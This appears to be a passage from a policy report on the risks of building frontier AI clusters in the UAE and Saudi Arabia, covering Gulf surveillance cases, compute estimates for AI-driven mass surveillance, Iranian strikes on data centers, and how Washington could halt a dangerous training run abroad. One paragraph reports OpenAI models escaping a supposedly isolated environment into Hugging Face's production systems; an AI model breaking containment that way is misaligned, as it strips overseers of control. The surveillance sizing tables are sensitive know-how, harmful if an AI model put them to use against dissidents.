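Reuters revealed in January 2019 that former US intelligence staff had worked in Abu Dhabi on Project Raven, a hacking program for the UAE. DarkMatter, an Emirati company, took it over in 2016. The program's targets included Mansoor, journalists, foreign officials and some Americans. In 2021 three of the former operatives agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to resolve US criminal charges.

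Security forces raided Mansoor's home in March 2017. A court sentenced him to ten years, and in July 2024 another court added fifteen after a mass trial. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the first conviction rested entirely on his human rights work, including emails and WhatsApp messages to foreign rights groups. The Federal Supreme Court rejected his appeal against the second sentence in March 2025. The UAE denies mistreating him in prison but does not let independent observers visit. He was still in prison in August 2026, according to a letter from a Dutch group of Amnesty International (2026) to the UAE's president.

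### Saudi agents and Saudi spyware

Saudi Arabia's record includes findings by courts in two countries. In January 2026 the High Court in London held the kingdom responsible for hacking a Saudi satirist's phones with Pegasus spyware in 2018 and for a physical attack on him in London (Saini, 2026, *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*). Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab had sorted 1,091 Pegasus servers into 36 groups, each presumably belonging to one government customer. All six publicly known targets of one group had Saudi connections, and the satirist's phones had received links to that group's servers, including a link disguised as a delivery notice. The court awarded the satirist £3 million, according to Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying*.

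Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part in the case, so the judge decided it without a full trial. That makes the ruling a little weaker as evidence, but another judge had reached the same conclusion in 2022, after considering evidence from the kingdom's lawyers. Saini also cites a 2021 finding by an English family court that the ruler of Dubai, one of the UAE's seven emirates, had authorized the use of Pegasus against the mother of his children.

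The kingdom also obtained private data by bribing a Twitter employee. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, looked up private details of Saudi critics' accounts for a Saudi official. In return he received a luxury watch and at least $200,000, according to trial evidence described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*. Axios' *Former Twitter employees charged with spying on behalf of Saudi Arabia* (2019) reports that prosecutors said a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, accessed more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. One belonged to Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada whom the Saudi Pegasus operator targeted three years later. Alzabarah fled to Saudi Arabia and has not been tried.

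In June 2026 the US Supreme Court reversed one of Abouammo's convictions, for faking an invoice, because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong district, according to *SCOTUS* (2026), a case note for public defenders. The Court did not question that he had passed information to the Saudi official.

### ToTok and G42

The case closest to the Abu Dhabi campus is ToTok, a free Emirati messaging and video-calling app. It spread quickly in a country that restricts calls on WhatsApp and Skype. The New York Times' *It Seemed Like a Popular Chat App. It’s Secretly a Spy Tool* reported in December 2019 that the UAE government used the app to try to track every conversation and movement of its users. The newspaper relied on its own investigation and on American officials who knew of a classified assessment. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who examined the app for the Times, found no hidden malware.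 The app could collect data without it because users had granted access to their contacts, location, microphone and camera.

The Times linked ToTok to Pax AI, a data-mining firm with offices in the same building as the UAE's signals intelligence agency. The Associated Press then found that ToTok's only registered shareholder was G42, whose chief executive, Peng Xiao, had run a DarkMatter subsidiary. The minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote in a report that Xiao had also run the app. ToTok's co-creator told the Associated Press that he knew of no ties to Emirati intelligence, and the UAE's telecoms regulator said that the country's laws prohibit unlawful interception. Apple and Google removed the app, though Google cited only a "policy issue", according to DW's *ToTok app 'spying tool' for UAE* (2019).

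Much of the public case against ToTok therefore depends on a classified assessment that outsiders can't check. The ownership link, which is what matters for AI chips, is easier to establish. G42 has since promised Microsoft and the US government strict controls on American technology, and MEA Tech Watch reports that the company promotes its own model of "responsible AI" in countries including Kazakhstan and Malaysia. The security promises were designed mainly to keep technology from China and would not necessarily stop an Emirati agency from using it on people in the UAE.

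### Findings from 2025 and 2026

Neither government has become noticeably more tolerant since the AI deals. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes surveillance at home and abroad that has led to widespread self-censorship. In January 2025 the UAE put 11 dissidents and their relatives on its terrorism list without a hearing. Anyone in the country who communicates with them now risks life in prison. The government could find suspects under this law using only a record of who has messaged whom.

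Between December 2024 and February 2025, Saudi Arabia released at least 44 people jailed for peaceful expression. But according to Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia*, those released face travel bans and surveillance, and many others are still in prison. In June 2025 the kingdom executed Turki al-Jasser, a journalist known for exposing royal corruption, after a secret trial. It also detained a British citizen, Ahmed al-Doush, over years-old social media activity.

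### What a language model adds

Spyware and apps like ToTok collect far more than people can read. Suppose the 10 million people in the UAE each send 100 messages a day. An analyst who read one every five seconds would read 5,760 in an eight-hour day, so reading all one billion would take about 174,000 analysts. Governments have therefore relied on keyword searches and picking a few people to watch. Keyword searches miss jokes, hints and dialect, and most of the UAE's residents are migrants who write in dozens of languages.

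A language model can read all of it. It can transcribe a call in Malayalam, translate it, judge whether the speaker is angry about unpaid wages or planning a strike, and match the speaker to a visa record and an old social media account. It could process messages stored years ago just as easily, which would make cases like al-Doush's much easier to bring.

An AI surveillance system would make mistakes. Wrongly flagging 1% of 10 million residents would lead to false accusations against 100,000 people. A second, more careful model could remove many of the false alarms, but a government that holds closed trials has less reason to use one. People who know that a machine reads everything will also censor themselves, whether or not it is accurate.

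A government can analyze messages with AI only if it can get them. WhatsApp encrypts messages between the sender's phone and the recipient's, and no number of AI chips in a data center will break that encryption. The government still needs spyware on the phone, an app it controls or a person inside the company.

### How much computing it would take

The estimate below assumes the government already has the data. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the estimate cautiously assumes that it achieves 20% of that in practice. A capable model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process each one. One chip can therefore process 1,000 tokens a second, or 86 million a day.

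The calculation allows 200 tokens per message, which covers the message, some of the surrounding conversation and a short note on the result. The figure of 100 messages per person is also generous, since WhatsApp's figures from 2020 imply about 50 per user. The workload would then need 10 million people × 100 messages × 200 tokens ÷ 86 million, or about 2,300 chips.

The estimate for calls is based on assumptions of 30 minutes per person per day, 200 tokens per minute of speech, and software that transcribes a hundred times faster than people talk. For cameras, each image counts as 250 tokens. As before, an AI agent that investigates one person around the clock counts as one H100-equivalent.

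| Task in a country of 10 million | H100-equivalents | Share of the first 200 MW (253,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Read every text message | 2,300 | 0.9% |
| Transcribe and read every call | 2,800 | 1.1% |
| Full-time agents for 10,000 suspects | 10,000 | 4% |
| 500,000 cameras, an image every ten seconds | 12,500 | 5% |
| 500,000 cameras, an image every second | 125,000 | 49% |
| A full-time agent for every resident | 10 million | 40 times the whole phase |

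Processing the messages and calls together would require about 29 of Nvidia's GB300 servers and 4 MW of power. Saudi Arabia, with about 35 million people, would need 3.5 times as much, or about 14 MW, which is still only 7% of the first phase. Soliman offered a rule of thumb in the same range, in a remark quoted by IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, that 1 MW is enough to support a mid-sized national-language model for an entire country.

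These estimates are rough, but even if those in the first two rows were ten times too low, the work would still fit in a fifth of the first phase. They are more likely to be too high, because a government could run a small model over everything and send only the suspicious messages to a larger one. The chips that the United States has already allowed G42 and Humain to buy would be more than enough.

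Large clusters become useful for surveillance when a government wants to watch everyone closely all the time. Using a capable model to analyze half a million camera feeds every second would take half of the campus's first phase, though ordinary face recognition needs much less. Assigning an AI investigator to every resident would take about 8 GW at the first phase's efficiency, but with the newer chips expected in later buildings, the 5 GW campus might just be enough. No state has ever had that many investigators, and a ruler who expected AI to get much better might want them.

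Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would allow Emirati companies only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. That limit would do little to restrain surveillance, because such models can still analyze text messages well.

A large cluster could also let a government collect more personal data. A chatbot running on it could have users in many countries, and people tell chatbots about their health, debts and politics. If the operator stored those conversations in Abu Dhabi, Emirati agencies could demand them or recruit an employee to obtain them, as Saudi Arabia did at Twitter. Before Google opened a cloud region in Saudi Arabia in 2023, Amnesty International UK similarly warned that the region could give Saudi authorities access to activists' data.

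### Whether China would sell the same tools

Supporters of the deals reply that if American companies refused, Chinese ones would sell surveillance systems to the Gulf without asking questions. They are largely right about systems that read messages. If Huawei exported 5% of its 2026 chip output, an eighth of those exported chips could process every message and call in the UAE, and capable Chinese models are free to download. According to MEA Tech Watch, Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations says Chinese AI is already part of Emirati surveillance and will stay there for years.

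The reply is weaker for continuous video analysis, which would need nearly three times those exports. The reply also gets the history wrong. The spyware aimed at Mansoor came from Germany, Italy and Israel, and Project Raven hired Americans. Gulf governments bought from companies in democracies because those companies had the best tools. Refusing to sell the best tools can make spying slower, more expensive or easier to detect, even when a cruder substitute is available.

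The availability of Chinese alternatives is also a poor reason to drop conditions, because an American company that runs a model for a ministry can cut off the ministry's access, which a supplier of downloadable models cannot do.

### When the customer is the host government

Cloud companies check customers mainly to find out who is really renting their chips. These checks can expose a Chinese company hiding behind a local one, but an Emirati ministry is a legitimate customer that could use the same account to translate both tax forms and intercepted messages. An intelligence agency could also rent chips through G42, which would then be responsible for checking colleagues of its own chairman.

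Usage policies directly restrict what models may be used for. OpenAI's policy, for example, bans mass surveillance and persecution. To enforce the ban, the company has to detect violations and be willing to act on them. Governments usually want their data kept private from the supplier, which makes violations hard to detect. OpenAI's open models already run in Saudi data centers, and the company cannot see how they are used.

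A case involving Israel shows the value and limits of such policies. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An earlier Microsoft review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the reports, Microsoft investigated again and shut off some of the unit's services. A company can therefore enforce its rules against a friendly government, but Microsoft did so only after journalists with inside sources exposed the violation. Much of the data was also in the Netherlands. In Abu Dhabi, sources would risk long prison terms, and the host government could retaliate against the company's data center.

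Audit rights could help with the first problem. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want Gulf governments to give American companies and officials enough access to verify how and where they use American systems. Auditors can count chips and check who has an account, but they can't learn that a ministry is reading dissidents' messages without seeing the ministry's data or detailed records of its requests. A government that won't let observers visit Mansoor is unlikely to show auditors its intelligence files. Audits are more realistic for commercial customers, and for confirming that a cluster reserved for an American tenant isn't also being used for government work.

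### What companies owe under the UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. The principles are not legally binding, but many large technology companies say they follow them. Under the principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even if the local government does not. They should look for likely harms before making a deal, act on what they find, track the results and report on them. When local law conflicts with human rights, companies should honor those rights as far as they can.

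A company's duty to respond to a harm depends on its part in it. If OpenAI ran a model for a ministry knowing that the ministry used it to find dissidents, OpenAI would be contributing to the abuse, and it should stop and help provide a remedy. If G42 later misused chips it had bought from Nvidia, Nvidia's responsibility would usually be weaker, because the harm would be linked to its products through a business relationship. Nvidia should still use whatever leverage it has to prevent the harm. But a seller that ignored clear warnings could also be contributing.

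Rights groups say that companies and governments have neglected human rights risks in the Gulf. ADHRB's *US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* (2025) notes that Saudi Arabia has left its AI market largely unregulated, so companies can't count on local rules to prevent abuse. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the “AI race” human rights should not be left behind* (2025) argues that Washington's push for deregulation sidesteps human rights concerns in the Gulf. In *Bad for human rights and for business*, Access Now asks Amazon to halt its planned Saudi cloud region and address the likely harms.

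The Guiding Principles don't require companies to leave every repressive country. If a company can't prevent a serious harm, it should try to increase its leverage, and if that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account how leaving would affect people's rights. Leaving is much harder once a quarter of the company's computing is in the country. OpenAI therefore has more leverage before it signs a lease in Abu Dhabi than afterward, and it should use that leverage to get audit rights, limits on stored conversations and a right to leave if the government misuses its models.

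## Exposure of Gulf data centers to war

Foreign governments, as well as the host government, can take a Gulf data center offline. In March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, and six months later Amazon told customers that some of their data could not be recovered. None of the three was a frontier training cluster, but they are the best available evidence of how long a large Gulf data center stays offline after a strike.

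### From the March strikes to December

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28. Before dawn on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE. The strikes started fires and knocked out banking apps, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). Another drone struck close to an Amazon site in Bahrain. In a notice quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting.

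Cloud companies prepare for fires and power cuts by dividing each region into availability zones, separate sites that can take over from one another. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once, which standard recovery plans don't cover. Customers had to rely on whatever copies they kept elsewhere. 404 Media reported that Amazon advised them to restore their systems in other regions, "ideally in Europe".

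Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). The Guard also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia sites. G42 was one of only two non-American companies on the list, according to Responsible Statecraft.

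In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. It showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The Straits Times reports that two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran during the war.

A ceasefire was in effect by the end of April, but both Amazon regions were still down. On April 30, Tanna of Reuters reported, Amazon said that neither region could support customers' applications, that it had stopped billing for both, and that repairs would take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) counted 37 disrupted services in the UAE that week. Some later accounts date the first attack to April 30, probably because Amazon made its statement that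 day.

The fighting resumed. In late June the two sides agreed again to stop, according to Iran Herald's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*, but that agreement didn't last either. *US launches new strikes on Iran, hits Bushehr IRGC facility* (Hilotin, Vasundharadevi and Lacsina, 2026) describes American strikes in July, with drones over Kuwait and air raid sirens in Bahrain. On July 21 Iran hit Amazon's Bahrain data center again, this time with a missile. By early August the two sides had attacked at least five data centers between them, including one in Iran struck by the United States, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report.

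On September 15, 198 days after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Most customers had already moved to other regions.

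By early December the war had become mostly a contest over shipping. American forces were blockading Iran and had turned back 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. *Trump rules out Iran deal* (Borbon, Nandkeolyar et al., 2026) reports that Trump wanted no further agreement with Tehran, though Pakistan was offering to host talks. Saudi Arabia also faces a threat from the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The kingdom had just intercepted another Houthi missile aimed at Riyadh, according to *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Pavithran, Menon et al., 2026).

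The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi had apparently not opened yet, so it is due to start up in a country with no peace settlement.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Six people described the review to Reuters, and four of them expected a network of data centers across the UAE to replace the single 10-square-mile campus. According to The Straits Times, officials were considering building some halls underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new plans also include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling.

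Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a decision or how the changes would affect cost and schedule. G42 replied that work was going ahead as planned, but that the project's details were "subject to continuous review". Both accounts can be true, since the reported changes to the first phase are modest and the larger ones affect phases that have not started.

Spreading the cluster across separate sites would help less than it might seem to. The first 200 MW already consists of two buildings, and a single drone that got through would probably disable at most one, unless it hit a substation or cooling plant that both used. Separate sites remove that shared weakness and force an attacker to find and hit more targets. But each site needs its own radar and interceptors, or has to go without them. Each also needs its own inspectors if an agreement ever requires them.

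Building a data center underground protects the chips much better than the facility as a whole. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a 200 MW hall inside a mountain has to release that heat outside. The cooling towers or fans and the incoming power lines would still be exposed.

### What a strike does to a training run

A strike need not destroy much of the work already done on a model, because training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other numbers needed to resume training. Developers use checkpoints because chips in large clusters fail often. When Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3, released in 2024, unexpected failures stopped the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours.

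A checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights takes up about 14 terabytes in common number formats. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could send it to another country in under five minutes. A laboratory that sent a checkpoint abroad every hour would lose about an hour of training even if the cluster were destroyed.

Finding somewhere to continue training is the harder problem. Suppose a strike stops a 100-day run on day 60, and the laboratory can find a cluster with a third of the computing power. The remaining 40 days of work would take 120, finishing the model 80 days late. The laboratory could instead finish on time by reassigning chips that serve its customers or researchers, if it had enough of them at one site or at well-connected sites.

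Limited damage can also stop a large training run. The chips in a run depend on one another's results, so a hit on a substation, a cooling plant or the switches that connect the halls can idle tens of thousands of undamaged chips. Losing a few servers is a minor problem, because the software can restart from the last checkpoint without them. An inference site is disrupted less by a hit on shared equipment, because any server that still has power, cooling and a connection can keep answering requests.

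Power equipment could take longest to replace, because transformers and turbines are backlogged. A careful owner would keep spare transformers, which cost millions of dollars each, far less than the revenue they protect. But owners would not leave billions of dollars' worth of spare chips in storage while computing is scarce.

A Gulf war can also slow the production of new chips. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the IISS analysis, notes that Qatar supplies over a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and much of the gas that generates electricity in Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. EnterpriseAM's *The AI race continues at full speed in the GCC* reports that disruption at a Saudi petrochemical complex tightened the supply of a resin used in circuit boards. These shortages would affect a data center in Texas too, so moving the clusters elsewhere doesn't end the industry's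 exposure to the Gulf. But it does avoid the risk of losing chips to a strike while the war makes replacements scarce.

The war probably prolonged Amazon's outage as much as the damage did. Amazon said during the recovery that it was putting staff safety first, and few companies would install new equipment in a building that Iran might hit again, as it did in Bahrain. The operator of a training cluster would face the same choice with much more expensive equipment, so an outage could last for the rest of the war plus the time needed for repairs.

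### Spare capacity and the Abqaiq precedent

Supporters can point to the faster recovery of Abqaiq, a Saudi oil processing plant. An attack there in September 2019 briefly halted nearly half of the kingdom's oil output, but Saudi Aramco restored full production within weeks by using spare capacity and duplicate processing lines and replacing parts quickly. IISS concludes that redundancy can reverse even devastating damage.

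The experience of Amazon's customers supports this to some extent, since most of them resumed work in other regions. But Aramco was able to repair Abqaiq without further attacks. It also had spare capacity to use, while a frontier laboratory rarely has a spare gigawatt. The precedent is therefore encouraging for inference, which a company can spread over its remaining servers, but much less so for a training run that fills the only suitable cluster.

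The loss would matter little to the United States as a whole. At the pace SemiAnalysis expects for 2026, American construction would replace the first Abu Dhabi phase in about five days and the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE in about 24 days, counting the power for cooling. The loss would matter more to the tenant, because other companies have already claimed most of the new capacity.

### Drones, interceptors and chips

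Attacking a data center costs far less than building one. Public estimates usually put a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and a Patriot PAC-3 interceptor at about $4 million. Epoch AI's figure of $37.9 billion for a gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is a reasonable starting point for estimating the cost of the chips. Subtracting construction at $12 million per megawatt leaves about $26 billion for roughly 7,000 servers of 72 chips each and the network between them.

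| Item | Approximate cost | Number that $26 billion would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed drone | $20,000–50,000 | 520,000–1.3 million |
| One AI chip, with its share of the server and network | $50,000 | 510,000 |
| Server with 72 chips | $3.6 million | 7,100 |
| Patriot interceptor | $4 million | 6,500 |

A drone costs no more than one of the chips it might destroy, and an interceptor costs slightly more than a whole server. A megawatt of servers is worth about $26 million, however, so firing two interceptors at one drone, for $8 million, can still save money if the drone would otherwise destroy at least a third of a megawatt of servers.

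The number of interceptors is the tighter limit. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 PAC-3s in 2025, enough to stop 300 drones at two per target. A state can stop slow drones with cheaper defenses, including guns, jamming, guided rockets fired from aircraft, and the small interceptor drones that Ukraine buys for a few thousand dollars each. These defenses are little use against ballistic missiles, so a state under attack from both drones and missiles has to save its best interceptors for the missiles.

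Gulf governments answer that their defenses worked. IISS agrees, and reports that the UAE intercepted thousands of missile and drone attacks. This is an impressive record, but the risk to a data center depends on how many attacks get through. If defenders stop each drone independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* drones gets through is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With a 95% interception rate, the chance that at least one of 20 drones gets through is 64%. With a 99% rate, it is 18% for 20 drones and 87% for 200.

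Those odds apply only if Iran aims that many drones at one site, and in 2026 it had many other targets. Still, the defenses failed to protect two Amazon sites on the second day of the war. Even a military post can be vulnerable. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at one in Kuwait, in what CBS News calls the deadliest strike of the war on US troops.

### Who pays for the damage

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate cover. That cover has become expensive, and some owners can't get it. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some insurers weren't comfortable taking on certain risks and that some clients were hesitating to go ahead. Philip Wray of the insurer MSIG USA said there was little anyone could do to harden what is essentially a giant warehouse, though underground halls would be an exception.

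By a rough calculation, a 2.3% annual chance of a major strike, or about once in 43 years on average, would cancel the savings from the Gulf's cheap electricity. If a strike destroyed a tenth of a 1 GW site, a $3.8 billion loss, and stopped the rest for six months, lost revenue would add about $12 billion at the Carnegie report's $2 billion a month. The total would be nearly $16 billion. At a 2.3% annual chance, the expected loss would equal the $370 million a year that the Saudi electricity tariff saves.

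The assumption that the whole site stops is pessimistic, and an owner with buildings on several sites would lose less. But Iran struck the same Bahrain data center twice in five months, which makes a risk of 2.3% a year hard to dismiss. The extra revenue might justify the risk if the Gulf could open a cluster six months before anyone else, but so far it hasn't been that fast.

The American tenant might not bear most of the physical loss. If G42 owns both the chips and the buildings, G42 and its insurers would pay to replace them. The UAE could also offer to insure the site itself to attract tenants. But OpenAI would still lose its computing, and compensation from Abu Dhabi would not make up for losing 80 days while competing with other laboratories.

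Data center plans worth $46.1 billion in the UAE and $35.3 billion in Saudi Arabia were still moving forward in May, according to EnterpriseAM, which quoted a Dubai adviser who expected investor confidence to recover quickly. The outlet also warned that the large cloud companies would start looking elsewhere if the war dragged on. The war has continued, and in September the Wall Street Journal described the attacks as adding a huge new risk for American companies considering Gulf investments.

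### Whether military use makes a data center a lawful target

After the July attack, Iran said it had struck Amazon's Bahrain site again because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

The usual legal test comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An attacker may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Even then, the expected harm to civilians and civilian property must not be excessive compared with that advantage. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but most states accept these rules as binding on everyone.

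A data center that processes targeting information could meet the first condition even if it also serves banks. A contract with the company that owns it is not enough, because the condition depends on how the particular building is used. Responsible Statecraft and IISS both report that American forces used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments in the war, and Responsible Statecraft adds that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. Both conclude that Gulf clouds were doing military and civilian work at the same time. The evidence they cite doesn't establish this, because Amazon's cloud spans dozens of regions and handles classified American work in dedicated ones. Amazon's Gulf sites may still have done military work.

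The second condition is also hard for Iran to meet. Destroying one building brings little advantage if the military can move its work to another region within hours, as most of Amazon's customers eventually did. Any advantage must be weighed against the outages at banks and the permanent loss of customers' data. Lawyers disagree about how much lost services and data count as civilian harm, but the fires and structural damage clearly do if the building was civilian.

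The United States is in a weak position to insist on a narrow definition of lawful targets, because the Pentagon's own legal manual defines them more broadly than most states do. The manual allows attacks on economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort, so a data center that earns large sums for a hostile government might qualify even if it does no military work. The United States has also attacked a data center in Iran.

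Stargate UAE would have a stronger legal claim to civilian protection if it did no military work. The reported plan to put the Emirati military's data inside mountains could help by leaving the other data halls more clearly civilian. But the treaty's word "purpose" covers intended future use, so an enemy could argue that a cluster training a frontier model for the Pentagon is already a military objective. Most lawyers would probably want a closer connection to the fighting.

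In practice, the law may do little to protect the cluster. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that data centers aren't labeled to show which ones hold military data, and that Iran sees Amazon as plainly American. Oracle, which is due to help operate Stargate UAE, shares a Pentagon contract with Amazon, so Iran could justify attacking the cluster the same way it justified attacking Amazon, even if the cluster never ran a military task.

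## US government control of offshore clusters in a crisis

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in July 2026, got out of an environment that the company believed was isolated and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If a model in training at Stargate UAE broke out of its test environment in a similar way, American officials would want to stop the run, secure the weights and inspect the site within hours. They could probably stop the run with a letter or a phone call to OpenAI. They would need the UAE's help to secure the weights and inspect the site, because its government controls access to the building.

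### The same order in Texas and in Abu Dhabi

American companies own and operate OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. In Abu Dhabi they would only operate the data center, because G42 is paying for the building and will probably own the chips.

| | Abilene, Texas | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the order | OpenAI, Oracle and the building's owner | OpenAI and Oracle; the UAE would have to instruct G42 |
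| Under what law | American law, though no statute clearly covers a dangerous training run | American law for OpenAI and Oracle; Emirati law for everyone on the site |
| Who can enter | Federal agents with a warrant | Emirati police and G42's staff; American officials if the UAE agrees |
| Who can refuse | The companies, until a court rules against them | The companies, G42 and the UAE government |

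Even in Texas, no federal statute clearly lets an official halt a training run for being dangerous. But the federal government does have police there. If agents have evidence of a crime, a federal judge can approve a search warrant by telephone, and the agents can then enter the building, take servers and leave the company to object in court later. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would probably provide that evidence, but an alarming test result might not.

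An American warrant has no force in Abu Dhabi. American troops are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the campus, but sending them into a data center without the UAE's permission would be an attack on the country that hosts them.

If the UAE wanted to help, it could act faster than anyone could at a site in Texas. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, could have the site's power cut within minutes of a call from Washington, without a judge's involvement. If he refused, Washington would have no comparable way to intervene.

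### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The Commerce Department has already forced an American company to take AI models offline worldwide. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer that evening because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time and saw no other way to be sure of complying.

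Officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable's users from accessing the hacking abilities of Mythos, its underlying model. They first tried persuasion. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that Commerce used an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, Commerce can immediately require one company to get an export license, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new rule. Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to a model.

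The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a few countries, including Russia and China, but barred all foreigners. Commerce had also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export law. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. Willful violations of export law carry up to 20 years in prison, and Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that month (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). One customer sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

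Washington can therefore get an American laboratory to act within hours, even on contested legal grounds. The Center for American Progress argues that the episode turned the administration's voluntary framework for frontier models into de facto licensing. Next time, Washington may not need to send a letter, because a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release will probably take a request seriously.

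However, the episode is a poor guide to controlling a foreign-owned data center. Anthropic switched off services it controlled itself. Nobody had to enter a data center, and no foreign state company is known to have owned the chips. The order also dealt with access to finished models and did not stop any training. Anthropic's American staff could have kept working with both models.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control could lock out researchers needed to fix the problem. Much of the staff at a site in Abu Dhabi would be foreign nationals under American law, so the same wording could also exclude some of the people needed to secure the servers.

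### Export controls on the weights

The Commerce Department would have a better legal case against a cluster in Abu Dhabi than it had against Fable. The June dispute over Fable was largely about whether someone abroad who types a question and gets an answer has received an export. Copying a model's weights to a server in Abu Dhabi is much more clearly an export, and Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the law best.

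No standing rule now covers weights specifically, though the Biden administration's diffusion framework did. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that outside a top tier of countries, only companies headquartered in that tier could store the weights of the most powerful closed models, and only in data centers that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security, staff and supply chains. OpenAI could have kept such weights at a compliant site in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not have. Because the Trump administration withdrew the framework, Commerce would have to write another letter in a crisis.

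A letter imposing a license requirement would restrict what OpenAI did next, but it would not bring back a copy of the weights that OpenAI had lawfully sent to Abu Dhabi the month before. The notice that ended the June controls listed "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" among the transactions that no longer needed a license, as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In-country transfer would matter most in Abu Dhabi, because it would cover OpenAI handing its weights to G42 inside the UAE.

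Weights trained in Abu Dhabi are a harder case because they were never exported from the United States. The Commerce Department might claim authority over them through the rules it applies to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. It would be making that argument about a model for the first time, possibly during the emergency.

### What could work within hours

The fastest method is remote shutdown. OpenAI's engineers in California could cancel the training job within minutes, as they would a failing run. The chips would go idle, and the latest checkpoint would remain on the site's storage. This works as long as the connection is up and nobody in Abu Dhabi interferes. Someone who cut the outside link first could keep the servers running, and OpenAI could not tell whether the servers had stopped.

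Commerce could also order OpenAI or Oracle to cut off a foreign customer. The companies would probably comply immediately, as Anthropic did, but the legal question from June would arise again. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The November rule on remote access mainly targets Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, so it would not help much against a dangerous run by an American tenant.

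If G42 itself were the problem, Commerce could issue a temporary denial order without a hearing, cutting the company off from American goods, software and technology for up to 180 days. The president could go further and freeze G42's American assets under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, though the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's output. Either measure could take effect the same day and would hurt G42 badly, but neither would shut down the chips in Abu Dhabi.

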